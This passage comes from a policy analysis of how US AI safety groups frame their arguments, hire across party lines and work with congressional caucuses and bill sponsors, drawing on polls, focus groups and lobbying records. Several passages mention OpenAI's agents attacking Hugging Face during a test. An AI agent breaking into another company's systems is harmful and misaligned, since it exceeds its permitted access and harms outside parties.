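But opponents of safety rules can also appeal to fears about national security. Axios (2025) reported that in May 2025 the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, spent seven figures on a television ad warning that "America can't lose this race to China". The White House has also cited national security in arguing for overriding state AI laws, saying that a single federal rule would help American developers compete.

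Most voters favor caution on AI despite the race with China. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, with Republicans again more opposed to regulation. The China argument against safety rules is therefore most persuasive to Republicans, the voters whom safety groups hope to win by framing AI safety as national security.

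International agreements raise a similar problem. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. Some conservative men in the focus groups feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Republicans may respond better to "an agreement that binds China" than to "international coordination".

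Another drawback of the security frame is secrecy. The tests in Trump's June 2026 order are secret for a good reason, since published results could help an attacker. But customers, outside researchers and state officials then cannot check whether a developer fixed the problems the tests found. A group that makes the security argument but also wants public audits may have given the government a reason to refuse them.

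Britain and the United States both moved toward framing AI safety as a security issue when they renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. They had announced the institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The British government wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and said it would not focus on bias or free speech.

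That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also evaluate foreign systems and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American companies. Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, so framing earlier safety work as a security matter had not protected it from suspicion.

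The testing survived in both countries. The American center later gained support from both parties, since the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted to fund it. No one can know whether it would have survived under its old name. In Britain, the ruling Labour Party made the change itself, so a hostile new government cannot fully explain why both countries made it. People who had wanted the British institute to study discrimination lost more from the change than people mainly worried about weapons.

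### Consumer protection

Carmakers have to meet federal safety standards, recall defective cars and pay damages when a defect hurts someone. A group using the consumer frame asks for similar rules on AI. These policies are familiar. Courts already know how to enforce them, and so does the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

Liability does too little to discourage companies from risking a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Tests before release could help, but they look more like the kind of regulation that Republican legislators oppose.

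Republican voters seem more open to the consumer protection framing than their legislators. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. The survey concentrated on Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan, and also included a national sample. Most respondents supported strong measures to regulate AI and penalize AI companies.

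Despite that support, the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis failed to get an AI "bill of rights" passed. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly did not believe that having no regulation was best.

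Voters who like a consumer rule can still find the case against it persuasive. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, 1,202 adults considered a proposal to require a government test for AI programs that would make important decisions about health care, hiring or banking. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The university still concluded that the public was more wary of unrestrained AI than of regulation.

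Opponents can also make a consumer rule look like a liberal project. The Daily Wire described an ad in which a woman asks a chatbot for help with Father's Day and it suggests honoring her "gestating parent" too. A narrator then warns that liberal lawmakers want to regulate AI on their own terms and asks viewers to support Trump's national AI legislation. The ad would work against a bill on discrimination by chatbots, but it could also hurt one that only required tests for dangerous abilities, since few viewers would know the difference.

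Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures, such as requiring companies to have a way to shut down an AI system in a crisis. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. A policy group can partly address these concerns by telling both audiences what a company would have to do and discussing the details of enforcement only with liberals.

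### Child safety

Hardly any politician wants to argue against protecting children from AI. Trump's plan to override state AI laws exempts child safety, so a state bill framed as child protection is more likely to survive if Congress adopts the plan. Advocates also use this frame in the wider fight over state laws. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign*, describes ads by Americans for Responsible Innovation that warned of risks to children and civil rights and asked voters in Lori Trahan's district to tell her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

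A law on chatbots for minors would do little about biological weapons or loss of control. A safety group that spends a year on age checks may get a law passed without getting anyone to test frontier models. Child safety is a better frame for defending state laws in general than for passing rules on the most advanced systems.

The popularity of the consumer protection framing makes it useful to companies too. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, sponsored a California bill on chatbots and children, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, responded by proposing a ballot initiative, which voters decide on directly. OpenAI then introduced a competing one. In January 2026 the group and OpenAI agreed on a compromise, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

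Several advocacy groups objected that the compromise would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age verification. After meeting the critics in February, the sponsors paused the initiative and turned to the legislature. They set up the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition to support that work. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and had pledged $10 million.

Some child safety organizations said that when the coalition asked for their endorsement, they did not know how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew after they found out. The San Francisco Standard described the coalition's policy priorities as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so the groups may not have objected to the priorities themselves.

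Critics could call this astroturf, a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but hides its organizers or funders. The label fits the recruiting better than the whole effort, because Common Sense Media had worked on the issue before OpenAI joined. Still, OpenAI got a large say in a debate about its own products. It had also used subpoenas to find out who was funding its nonprofit critics, which made its own coalition's silence about money harder to defend. Before endorsing a child safety campaign, a group should ask who pays for it and compare its proposals with the strongest bill already proposed.

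### Jobs

Protecting jobs is popular with both parties' voters, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 6,594 people whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI or keeping American companies in the lead. Harris voters chose helping workers by 67 to 15 percent and Trump voters by 50 to 24 percent. In the second option, companies would profit "while eliminating jobs", which few people would want to endorse. To pay for this help, 47 percent of Harris voters and 50 percent of Trump voters preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI.

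The frame is risky for a bipartisan group because one party can use it to win elections. Blue Rose Research pooled its tests of more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. One script claimed that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that this number had no credible basis. The test result could still be right, because false claims can persuade people, but opponents can easily attack a group that repeats the number.

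*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested the jobs frame more carefully. The survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans, in October and November 2024. Some read no message, and the others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

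The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced statement raised it by 4 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology.

But pessimism did not lead people toward any particular law. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition either. About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. When the team resurveyed 2,991 of them around two months later, the effect on their policy views had disappeared. A safety group can use the jobs frame to get people's attention, but it must then explain why its own bill is the answer.

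### What message experiments leave open

Few experiments have compared the other frames, and the one with the most relevant participants took place before ChatGPT's release. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails contained a story, others offered expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The stories and expert information focused on either technological competition, with examples such as the rivalry between the United States and China, or ethics, with examples such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

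Stories raised engagement by 34 percent compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff (2024) measured engagement by counting clicks on links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. They found that the two frames did equally well, regardless of party. A group can therefore send an office a good story about either problem without much fear that the office will ignore it. However, Republicans who clicked on the ethics story might still have voted against an ethics bill.

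FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Participants read either a short message or no message before answering questions. All the messages concerned bias in AI, so a group cannot use the results to judge whether a security message would work better.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) varied the policies people saw but not the arguments for them. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation, and left-right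 ideology made no difference. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Engagious came closer to testing a complete case for AI safety. In July and August 2026, the firm ran dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophe. It persuaded liberals fairly well, but not conservatives.

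For the August sessions, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports a large persuasive effect on views of future risks. But it did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other lines between them. It also did not say how many people took part or who paid for the work. The result justifies testing real incidents against expert warnings, but does not yet prove that incidents work better.

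None of these studies randomly assigned people to a security argument or a consumer argument for the same frontier AI bill, and none tested a child safety message on its own. A group could run that test itself by showing each version to 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats and asking whether they support the bill. Even with samples of that size, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points within one party between two equally effective messages, so a smaller gap would not justify rewriting the bill.

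### The Alliance for Secure AI's two ads

On 30 June 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI started a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area, with one ad for the right and another for the left, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

Viewers of Fox News and Newsmax saw Senator Ted Cruz ask Elon Musk the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, which Musk put at 20 percent. Steve Bannon then warned that higher productivity for technology companies would mean fewer jobs for workers. Viewers of MSNBC and CNN saw the journalist Ezra Klein predict an unprecedented disruption of the labor market, and then Bernie Sanders warn that today's jobs would not exist in 10 or 15 years.

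Both ads used the jobs frame, but only the conservative one mentioned extinction. The main difference was who delivered the warning. The focus groups a year later suggest Musk may have been a poor choice for conservatives. However, those groups did not see the conservative ad, and Cruz and Bannon may have helped it.

Cruz had championed the moratorium on state AI laws, and the ads came out a day before the Senate struck it. There is no evidence that the ads changed any votes, and they had very little time to do so.

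An opponent could easily have put the two ads side by side, as The Hill did. That comparison did little damage because the claims were compatible and the group had openly said it wanted to unite left and right. It would be much worse for a group to tell Republicans that a bill would speed up military AI and tell Democrats that the same bill would restrain it. Before running an ad, a group should ask whether it could show the ad to the other audience without explaining anything away.

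### An example: incident reporting in two frames

Suppose a group wants Congress to make AI companies report serious incidents. It could argue to a Republican on the Homeland Security Committee that OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, and that the next attack might hit a power grid or involve a model China had stolen. It could add that the government would need to know within a day, and that publishing the details could help an enemy.

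A policy group could argue to a Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee that carmakers must report safety defects, but an AI company can find a dangerous fault in its product and tell nobody. Customers would need to know which products had failed, and researchers would need the records to find patterns. Each argument is reasonable, but each would lead to a different law if a legislator took it literally.

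| | Security version | Consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Cyberattacks, help with weapons, stolen models and loss of control, including during internal tests | Injuries, financial losses and dangerous faults in products on the market |
| Who receives the report | Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's testing center | FTC |
| Deadline | 24 hours | 15 days |
| Who can read it | Officials with security clearance | Anyone, except for trade secrets and personal data |
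| Penalty for hiding an incident | Fines and loss of federal contracts | Fines and lawsuits by people harmed |

The consumer protection version might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and no customer was using them. The national security version would have covered the attack but kept the report from the public. It would not have covered a chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice.

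Sponsors could combine the two versions by using the list of incidents from both and splitting each report into a confidential technical part and a public summary. Similarly, California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which keeps the reports confidential and must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. A yearly summary is too slow for a customer deciding whether to use a product, so a federal bill could require one within 30 days unless officials explain why publishing it would help an attacker.

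The combined bill would probably go to more than one committee, and each could delay it. If the sponsors have time for only one version, a group worried about catastrophe should choose the security version, because it covers failures that happen before release. The group should also insist on the public summary from the start. Engagious found support for incident reporting among conservatives and liberals, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the group can use the same argument to defend the summary to both parties.

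## Hiring from both parties and how to test the signal

A Republican on the Homeland Security Committee may never hear the security argument for incident reporting unless someone at a policy group knows the committee's staff. Many groups therefore hire former members of Congress, former aides and outside lobbyists from both parties. They also want people to notice these hires, because a well-known Republican makes a group look less like a Democratic project.

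### What a hire from each party brings

Congressional aides get more requests for meetings than they can accept, and they are more likely to answer someone they used to work with. Some groups assign these contacts by party. ARI's job advertisement *Director of Government Affairs* makes the new hire responsible for relationships with Republican lawmakers and their staff, and asks for a strong network.

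Former aides also know how their own side talks. Someone who has worked for a Republican senator already knows that conservatives dislike the phrase "more regulation" but may accept a specific duty. Jason Green-Lowe had degrees in law and political science when he ran the Center for AI Policy, but still hired people with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill and often deferred to them.

New hires cannot always use their contacts immediately. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former representatives for one, and many senior aides face a one-year limit. They can still advise colleagues on whom to approach and what to say.

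### How much contacts are worth

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of contacts from the value of knowledge by measuring what happened to lobbyists' revenue when a senator they had once worked for left office. These lobbyists knew as much about policy and procedure as before, but they had lost a contact. Their revenue fell immediately, by 24 percent on average, and stayed lower for a long time. The loss was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

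The lobbyists had other contacts too, so the other 76 percent may not have been payment for expertise. The study measured what clients paid for lobbying, and they can pay a lot for access without getting the law they want.

Expertise has some value across party lines. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to the new subjects. But it also found that even politicians of the opposite party listened to some specialists. Lobbyists earned a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise. A group with good technical staff may therefore get some Republicans to listen without hiring a Republican, though hiring one would probably make this easier.

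The Center for AI Policy's outside lobbyists show why a list of former jobs should include dates. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists Cristina Antelo, a former legal fellow with the Senate Democrats' steering committee, and Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to the Republican representatives Michael Conaway and Todd Rokita who had also worked for a third, Sam Johnson. All three Republicans had left Congress by January 2021, more than two years before the center began work, so the pair was less balanced than it looked. Williams probably still knew aides who had moved to other offices, but his most valuable contacts had left. The firm filed reports for two quarters before the contract ended.

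### Cheap and costly signals

A costly signal is persuasive only if it is harder for an insincere sender to give than for a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He argued that a degree can help an employer pick good workers even if the course taught them nothing useful, as long as weaker workers find the degree harder to get. A $100,000 lobbying contract costs partisan and bipartisan groups the same amount, so it cannot help an outsider tell them apart.

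The table ranks five signs of support from the other party, from the cheapest to the most costly.

| Sign | Cost to the group | Cost to the person | Why it may still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on an advisory board | Almost nothing | A little reputation | Advisers rarely make decisions |
| Lobbying contract | Money | Little, since the lobbyist is paid | Either side can end it within months |
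| Senior hire | Salary and some influence over strategy | Possibly future jobs in their party | Colleagues may ignore the hire's advice |
| Chief executive | Control of daily strategy and of the group's public voice | Standing in their party | Donors or the board may hold the real power |
| Sitting member's vote for the group's bill | Often concessions in the text | Anger from party leaders, donors or voters | Popular bills attract votes from everyone |

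ARI's advisory board includes Tim Ryan, a former Democratic congressman; Stewart Baker, an assistant secretary of homeland security under George W. Bush; and Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. But ARI says its advisers have no official authority over its decisions and may not agree with its policies. ARI can therefore list Baker and Hammond without changing any bill or requiring them to defend one.

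Hiring Republican lobbying firms became common after Trump's victory. Sludge (2026) found that six firms led by Trump fundraisers or former staffers, including Michael Best & Friedrich, earned $145 million from new lobbying clients in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid Michael Best & Friedrich $110,000 that year and spent another $310,000 on its own lobbying, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, although the site could not confirm these figures when it checked them. Crypto companies and defense contractors hired the same six firms, so hiring one mainly shows that a client wanted to reach the administration.

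Sometimes an outside lobbying firm is not independent of the group that hires it. Allegiance Strategies (2025) reported $30,000 in lobbying income for one quarter from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity. Tyler Deaton was the only lobbyist on the contract. Siviq, a site that republishes tax data, lists Deaton as the fund's president and shows that the fund also paid Allegiance $937,500 for management and administration. A small nonprofit may have good reasons to run itself this way, but the contract is not evidence of support from an independent firm.

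Anthropic has tried several of these signals. It has paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists and has also hired firms close to Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It gave a board seat to a policy official from Trump's first term, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* reported. Yet by the spring of 2026, Trump had blacklisted the company from federal agencies and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk, as the Bull Moose Project noted with approval. The hires may have gained Anthropic access, but they did not prevent a serious policy dispute.

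A chief executive is harder to use as a token hire. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, managed campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and worked for Representatives Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul, all Texas Republicans. He speaks for the Alliance in public. When he praised Bernie Sanders for taking AI risk seriously, he risked annoying people who might hire him for their next campaign, though his salary offsets some of that risk.

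His policy director, Riki Parikh, comes from the other party. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed by the charity's advocacy arm, shows that Parikh worked for the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet. The form lists no past positions for Steinhauser because it covers government jobs, not campaign work. Someone who checked only this filing could mistake the Alliance for a Democratic group.

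The Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart jointly lead Public First Action. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reported that they set up a separate super PAC for each party's candidates. Stewart's role is a stronger signal than a seat on an advisory board because he publicly backs a cause that many in the Republican White House oppose. But he has left Congress and no longer faces Republican primary voters.

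The industry's election network, Leading the Future, also has leaders from both parties. Its two heads are Zac Moffatt, who co-founded a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, who used to work for Chuck Schumer, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The two networks want opposite things from Congress, so having leaders from both parties doesn't show that a group's policy is moderate or sensible.

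A sitting member's vote is the sign that carries the most political risk, because the member has to defend it at the next election. Its value as evidence depends on the bill. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium on state AI laws did not show which Republicans would be reliable allies. A Republican who sponsors an AI safety bill after the White House has told him to drop it gives much better evidence.

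### The charge that Republicans are there for show

The Bull Moose Project attacks the funding of AI safety groups and accuses them of using Republicans as cover. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes the Bull Moose Project's claim that they "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their staff, donors and policy agenda remain overwhelmingly Democratic. The Bull Moose Project says the movement has retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms. Its president, Buzzetti, also claims that these organizations have blocked the hiring of Republicans, but his announcement gives no example.

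The claim about donors is largely correct for the biggest donor, Dustin Moskovitz. All of his political donations have gone to Democrats, by the Bull Moose Project's count.

The claim about staff does not fit Public First Action or the Alliance, which has a Republican chief executive, but it fits Encode fairly well. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that several members of Encode's small staff have worked for Democratic lawmakers or left-leaning organizations. Encode's founder once interned for the left-wing congresswoman Cori Bush. The leader and policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes state safety laws, both came from Open Philanthropy.

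But the same article is good evidence against the claim about policy. Encode and the Secure AI Project had few Republicans on staff, yet they got Republican legislators in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah to sponsor bills they supported, all of which would make AI companies publish safety plans. In Nebraska the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March.

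Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative, in January 2026, days before he introduced his bill. A critic could say that the groups bought such support. The timing suggests that Encode and Fiefia were working together, but it is weaker evidence that the money changed his mind, because legislators usually start preparing a bill more than a few days before they introduce it. The donation was also a modest reward for defying the White House.

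Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that his group was nonpartisan and worked with policymakers of both parties at every level of government. The Secure AI Project said much of the interest came from officials who had approached it. In these replies, neither group disputed what the article reported about staff. Amy Kremer, the Trump ally who now leads Humans First, responded to a similar charge about money by saying her group had taken none from Moskovitz.

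Nobody can prove from a contract that a group hired a Republican "for cover", because a group that sincerely wanted Republican votes would hire the same person. More useful questions are whether that person has any influence and whether Republicans end up supporting the group's bills.

### Judging a group, with ARI as the example

Outsiders can check four things: the careers of a group's staff, its donors' political giving, the sponsors of the bills it endorses, and who still works with it after power changes hands. ARI is a good test case because it has a large staff and describes its approach as bipartisan.

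| What to count at ARI | Democratic or left-leaning | Republican or right-leaning | Neither or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who served in Congress or worked for a named member | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| The same, adding past jobs at groups close to one side | 7 | 2 | 27 |
| Government affairs staff | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Advisers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lead Senate sponsors of six bills ARI supported | 3 | 3 | 0 |

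The staff figures come from ARI's *Team* page, which listed 36 people in August 2026. Besides Carson, four had worked for Democratic members of Congress, and one, Mitch Kominsky, had worked for a Republican senator, John Barrasso of Wyoming. The wider count adds two people from left-leaning groups or a Democratic consulting firm, and one from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Several others had worked for agencies or committees, but the page does not give their party, so they are not counted.

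Five Democrats to one Republican is an imbalance, but it doesn't prove that ARI avoids Republicans. If ARI had chosen the party of each of the six by coin toss, at least five would have come from the same party about 22 percent of the time.

The seniority of hires matters as much as the number from each party. Doug Calidas, who worked for the Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Joe Manchin, is ARI's senior vice president of government affairs. Kominsky ranks one level below Calidas, but Kominsky's former boss is the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, so his contacts should be more valuable than those of a lobbyist whose former employers have retired.

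A staff page also shows only who works at a group at one point in time. Satya Thallam was senior vice president of government affairs at ARI and a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Satya Thallam*. ProPublica shows that he had worked in the White House budget office and for a Senate committee. By August 2026 he was no longer on ARI's staff list. Anyone judging a group should save dated copies of its staff page to see who has left.

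ARI's publicly known funding leans Democratic, because Moskovitz's organization recommended a large grant to it. But donors' votes and gifts are their own choices and do not show that ARI changed a policy to please them. Those choices matter more if the group's endorsements also favor Democrats.

ARI has endorsed bills led by both parties. Democrats led the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act on research computing and a bill for a commission on AI and jobs. Republicans led the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the GAIN AI Act on chip exports and another bill on workers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is weak evidence because it passed almost without opposition. The GAIN AI Act is better evidence because its lead sponsor, Jim Banks of Indiana, had to oppose Nvidia. But Banks was already a China hawk and may not have needed ARI to persuade him.

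For this count, a group's public endorsements are safer to use than its lobbying reports. The reports list bills without showing whether the lobbyist supported them, and the lists can be out of date. Allegiance Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in April, still included bills from 2023 that had died when an earlier Congress ended.

ARI has been through one change of power, in January 2025, and kept finding Republican bills to support. That is a good sign, but it didn't require ARI to sacrifice anything, because any group that wanted results in 2025 needed Republicans.

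The next Congress will be a more revealing test. From January, ARI will need Republican votes in the Senate but not in the House, and its staff could easily spend most of their time with the new Democratic chairs. House Republicans will also have to let many committee aides go when they lose the majority. If ARI hired some of those aides, it would be paying for contacts that had just lost much of their value, which a group interested only in appearances would be less likely to do.

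## Working through bipartisan forums, task forces and bills

The committee aides whom ARI might hire know how Congress handles a bill once a member has introduced it. Members of both parties also learn about AI together in less formal groups, such as caucuses and task forces. A caucus is a voluntary club for members who share an interest. A task force is a temporary group that party leaders appoint to study a subject and report back. Neither can pass a bill or send one to the floor, so a policy group that helps them does so in the hope that their members will write or support a bill later.

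### The caucuses, the forums and the task force

| Venue | Members | Whom they heard | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| House AI Caucus, since 2017 | Any representative may join; the co-chairs come from both parties | Guests at informal briefings | Bills by its leaders, such as the CREATE AI Act |
| Senate AI Caucus, since 2019 | Senators of both parties; Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, founded it | Guests at informal briefings | Early bills on AI research |
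| Senate AI Insight Forums, September to December 2023 | Two Democrats and two Republicans ran nine sessions for all senators | More than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates | A policy roadmap, May 2024 |
| House task force on AI, February to December 2024 | 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, under Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu | More than 100 officials, academics, lawyers and business leaders | A report with 89 recommendations |

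The Senate caucus probably has the best legislative record of the four. In 2019 Heinrich and Portman introduced a bill to expand and coordinate federal AI research, and Congress put a similar program into the defense act that became law in January 2021. The leaders of the House caucus, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023. It would have given university researchers access to computing power and data, but it died when that Congress ended.

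Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran the Insight Forums with Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. About half the guests at the first session were current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. The rest included the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji and the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Later sessions covered subjects such as elections, copyright and national security. The session on extreme risks brought together Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the investors most opposed to AI rules.

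In their roadmap, the four senators asked Congress to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on nonmilitary AI research and development. On most other subjects, they encouraged committees to consider legislation but offered no bill text. Congress did not approve the $32 billion before its term ended. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, addressed a problem listed in the roadmap, but Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote it separately, so the forums deserve little of the credit.

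Obernolte and Lieu's task force published its report in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, which left no time to pass any of its recommendations. The report favored updating the rules sector by sector over writing one comprehensive law. It set out the advantages and drawbacks of preemption and recommended more study. The 2026 proposal to make the Commerce Department's AI testing center permanent in law built on the task force's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Serving on the task force did not commit members to a shared policy, however. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was also a member, later proposed a halt to data center construction.

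Lau and colleagues report that the House caucus on AI safety, which started in November 2026, already has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why and tell Congress. A testing group that can explain an incident within a day or two should be more useful to these members than a group with a finished bill.

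### Closed doors, company guests and weak agreements

The Senate forums were closed to the press and the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that senators could not question the executives in public. Josh Hawley stayed away from the first session and complained that the Senate was asking monopolists for advice on their own regulation. Schumer replied that people would speak more frankly in private and that committees would still hold public hearings. His office also published written statements from the guests, but this only partly addressed the objection because the statements did not show what senators asked or what executives conceded.

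The complaint about too many company witnesses fits the first session better than the later ones. Companies know the most about how they build their models, so any serious inquiry has to hear from them. Famous chief executives also attract more senators than a professor does, and more than 60 senators came to that first session. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, joined other organizations in accusing the roadmap, in a "shadow report," of favoring industry over the people AI had harmed. The roadmap's one large number was for research spending, which both companies and universities wanted, so it does not prove that the guest list decided the outcome.

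The most serious complaint is that both parties could agree only on weak measures. At the first forum Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and by his account every guest raised a hand. The guests included Musk, Zuckerberg and the head of the AFL-CIO, but their agreement on such a broad question does not help anyone draft a law. The four senators answered that the roadmap was a guide for committees, which would write the bills. Obernolte and Lieu defended small steps by arguing that Congress could not settle such a fast-changing subject in one law.

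This is a reasonable defense of going slowly, but only if the later steps happen. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo said in September 2026, almost two years after the task force's report, that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the House floor. Both parties may support a weak measure because each expects something different to follow, but in this case very little followed.

### What a group can do at each stage

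Groups can first get involved when staff are choosing speakers. The majority picks most of the witnesses at a committee hearing, but the minority usually gets at least one, so a group should offer names to both sides. It helps to suggest someone the other party already respects, and to disclose any money or past jobs that connect the witness to the group.

A group can still file a written statement if the committee does not choose its witness. Few members will read it, but the aides who write a report afterward may look for a clear sentence to cite. A statement that answers one question the committee has asked is more useful to them than a general warning about AI.

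Staff briefings matter most between the first draft of a bill and its introduction, when sponsors can change the text without explaining why. Sponsors sometimes publish a discussion draft to invite such changes. If a group comments only that "the definition in section 2 is too broad", the aide still has to draft a fix, so the group should send replacement wording and a sentence on who would object to it. A charity should count that work as lobbying unless a committee has asked in writing for technical advice.

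The hardest part of a bipartisan bill is finding a lead sponsor in each party. The best candidates sit on the committee that will receive the bill, have worked on the subject before and get along with each other. A group should give both offices the same text and the same list of supporters. If it gives the Republican office a version with weaker penalties, aides in the two offices will notice as soon as they compare drafts.

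### The rule of two sponsors

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy advised advocates to insist that any bill they endorse have sponsors from both parties. He thought safety advocates had ignored this advice between 2022 and 2024, most damagingly when they pressed the Biden administration for an executive order on AI. An executive order needs no support from the other party, and he considered it careless to push for one that only Democrats backed.

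He also thought the advocates had gained little in return. A developer could have reported alarming test results to the government, as the order required, and released the model anyway. Stopping the release would have taken further measures, and he thought bypassing Congress had made those somewhat harder to pass.

Supporters of the order favored going around Congress because legislators seemed unlikely to act soon, and some advocates feared that dangerous systems would arrive first. Having to report a bad result also gives a company some reason to fix the problem. But Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued, which shows how fragile one party's policy can be. Green-Lowe doubted that the damage among Republicans was permanent. He attributed their opposition mostly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden did. The Republican aides he met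 in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the new administration's position.

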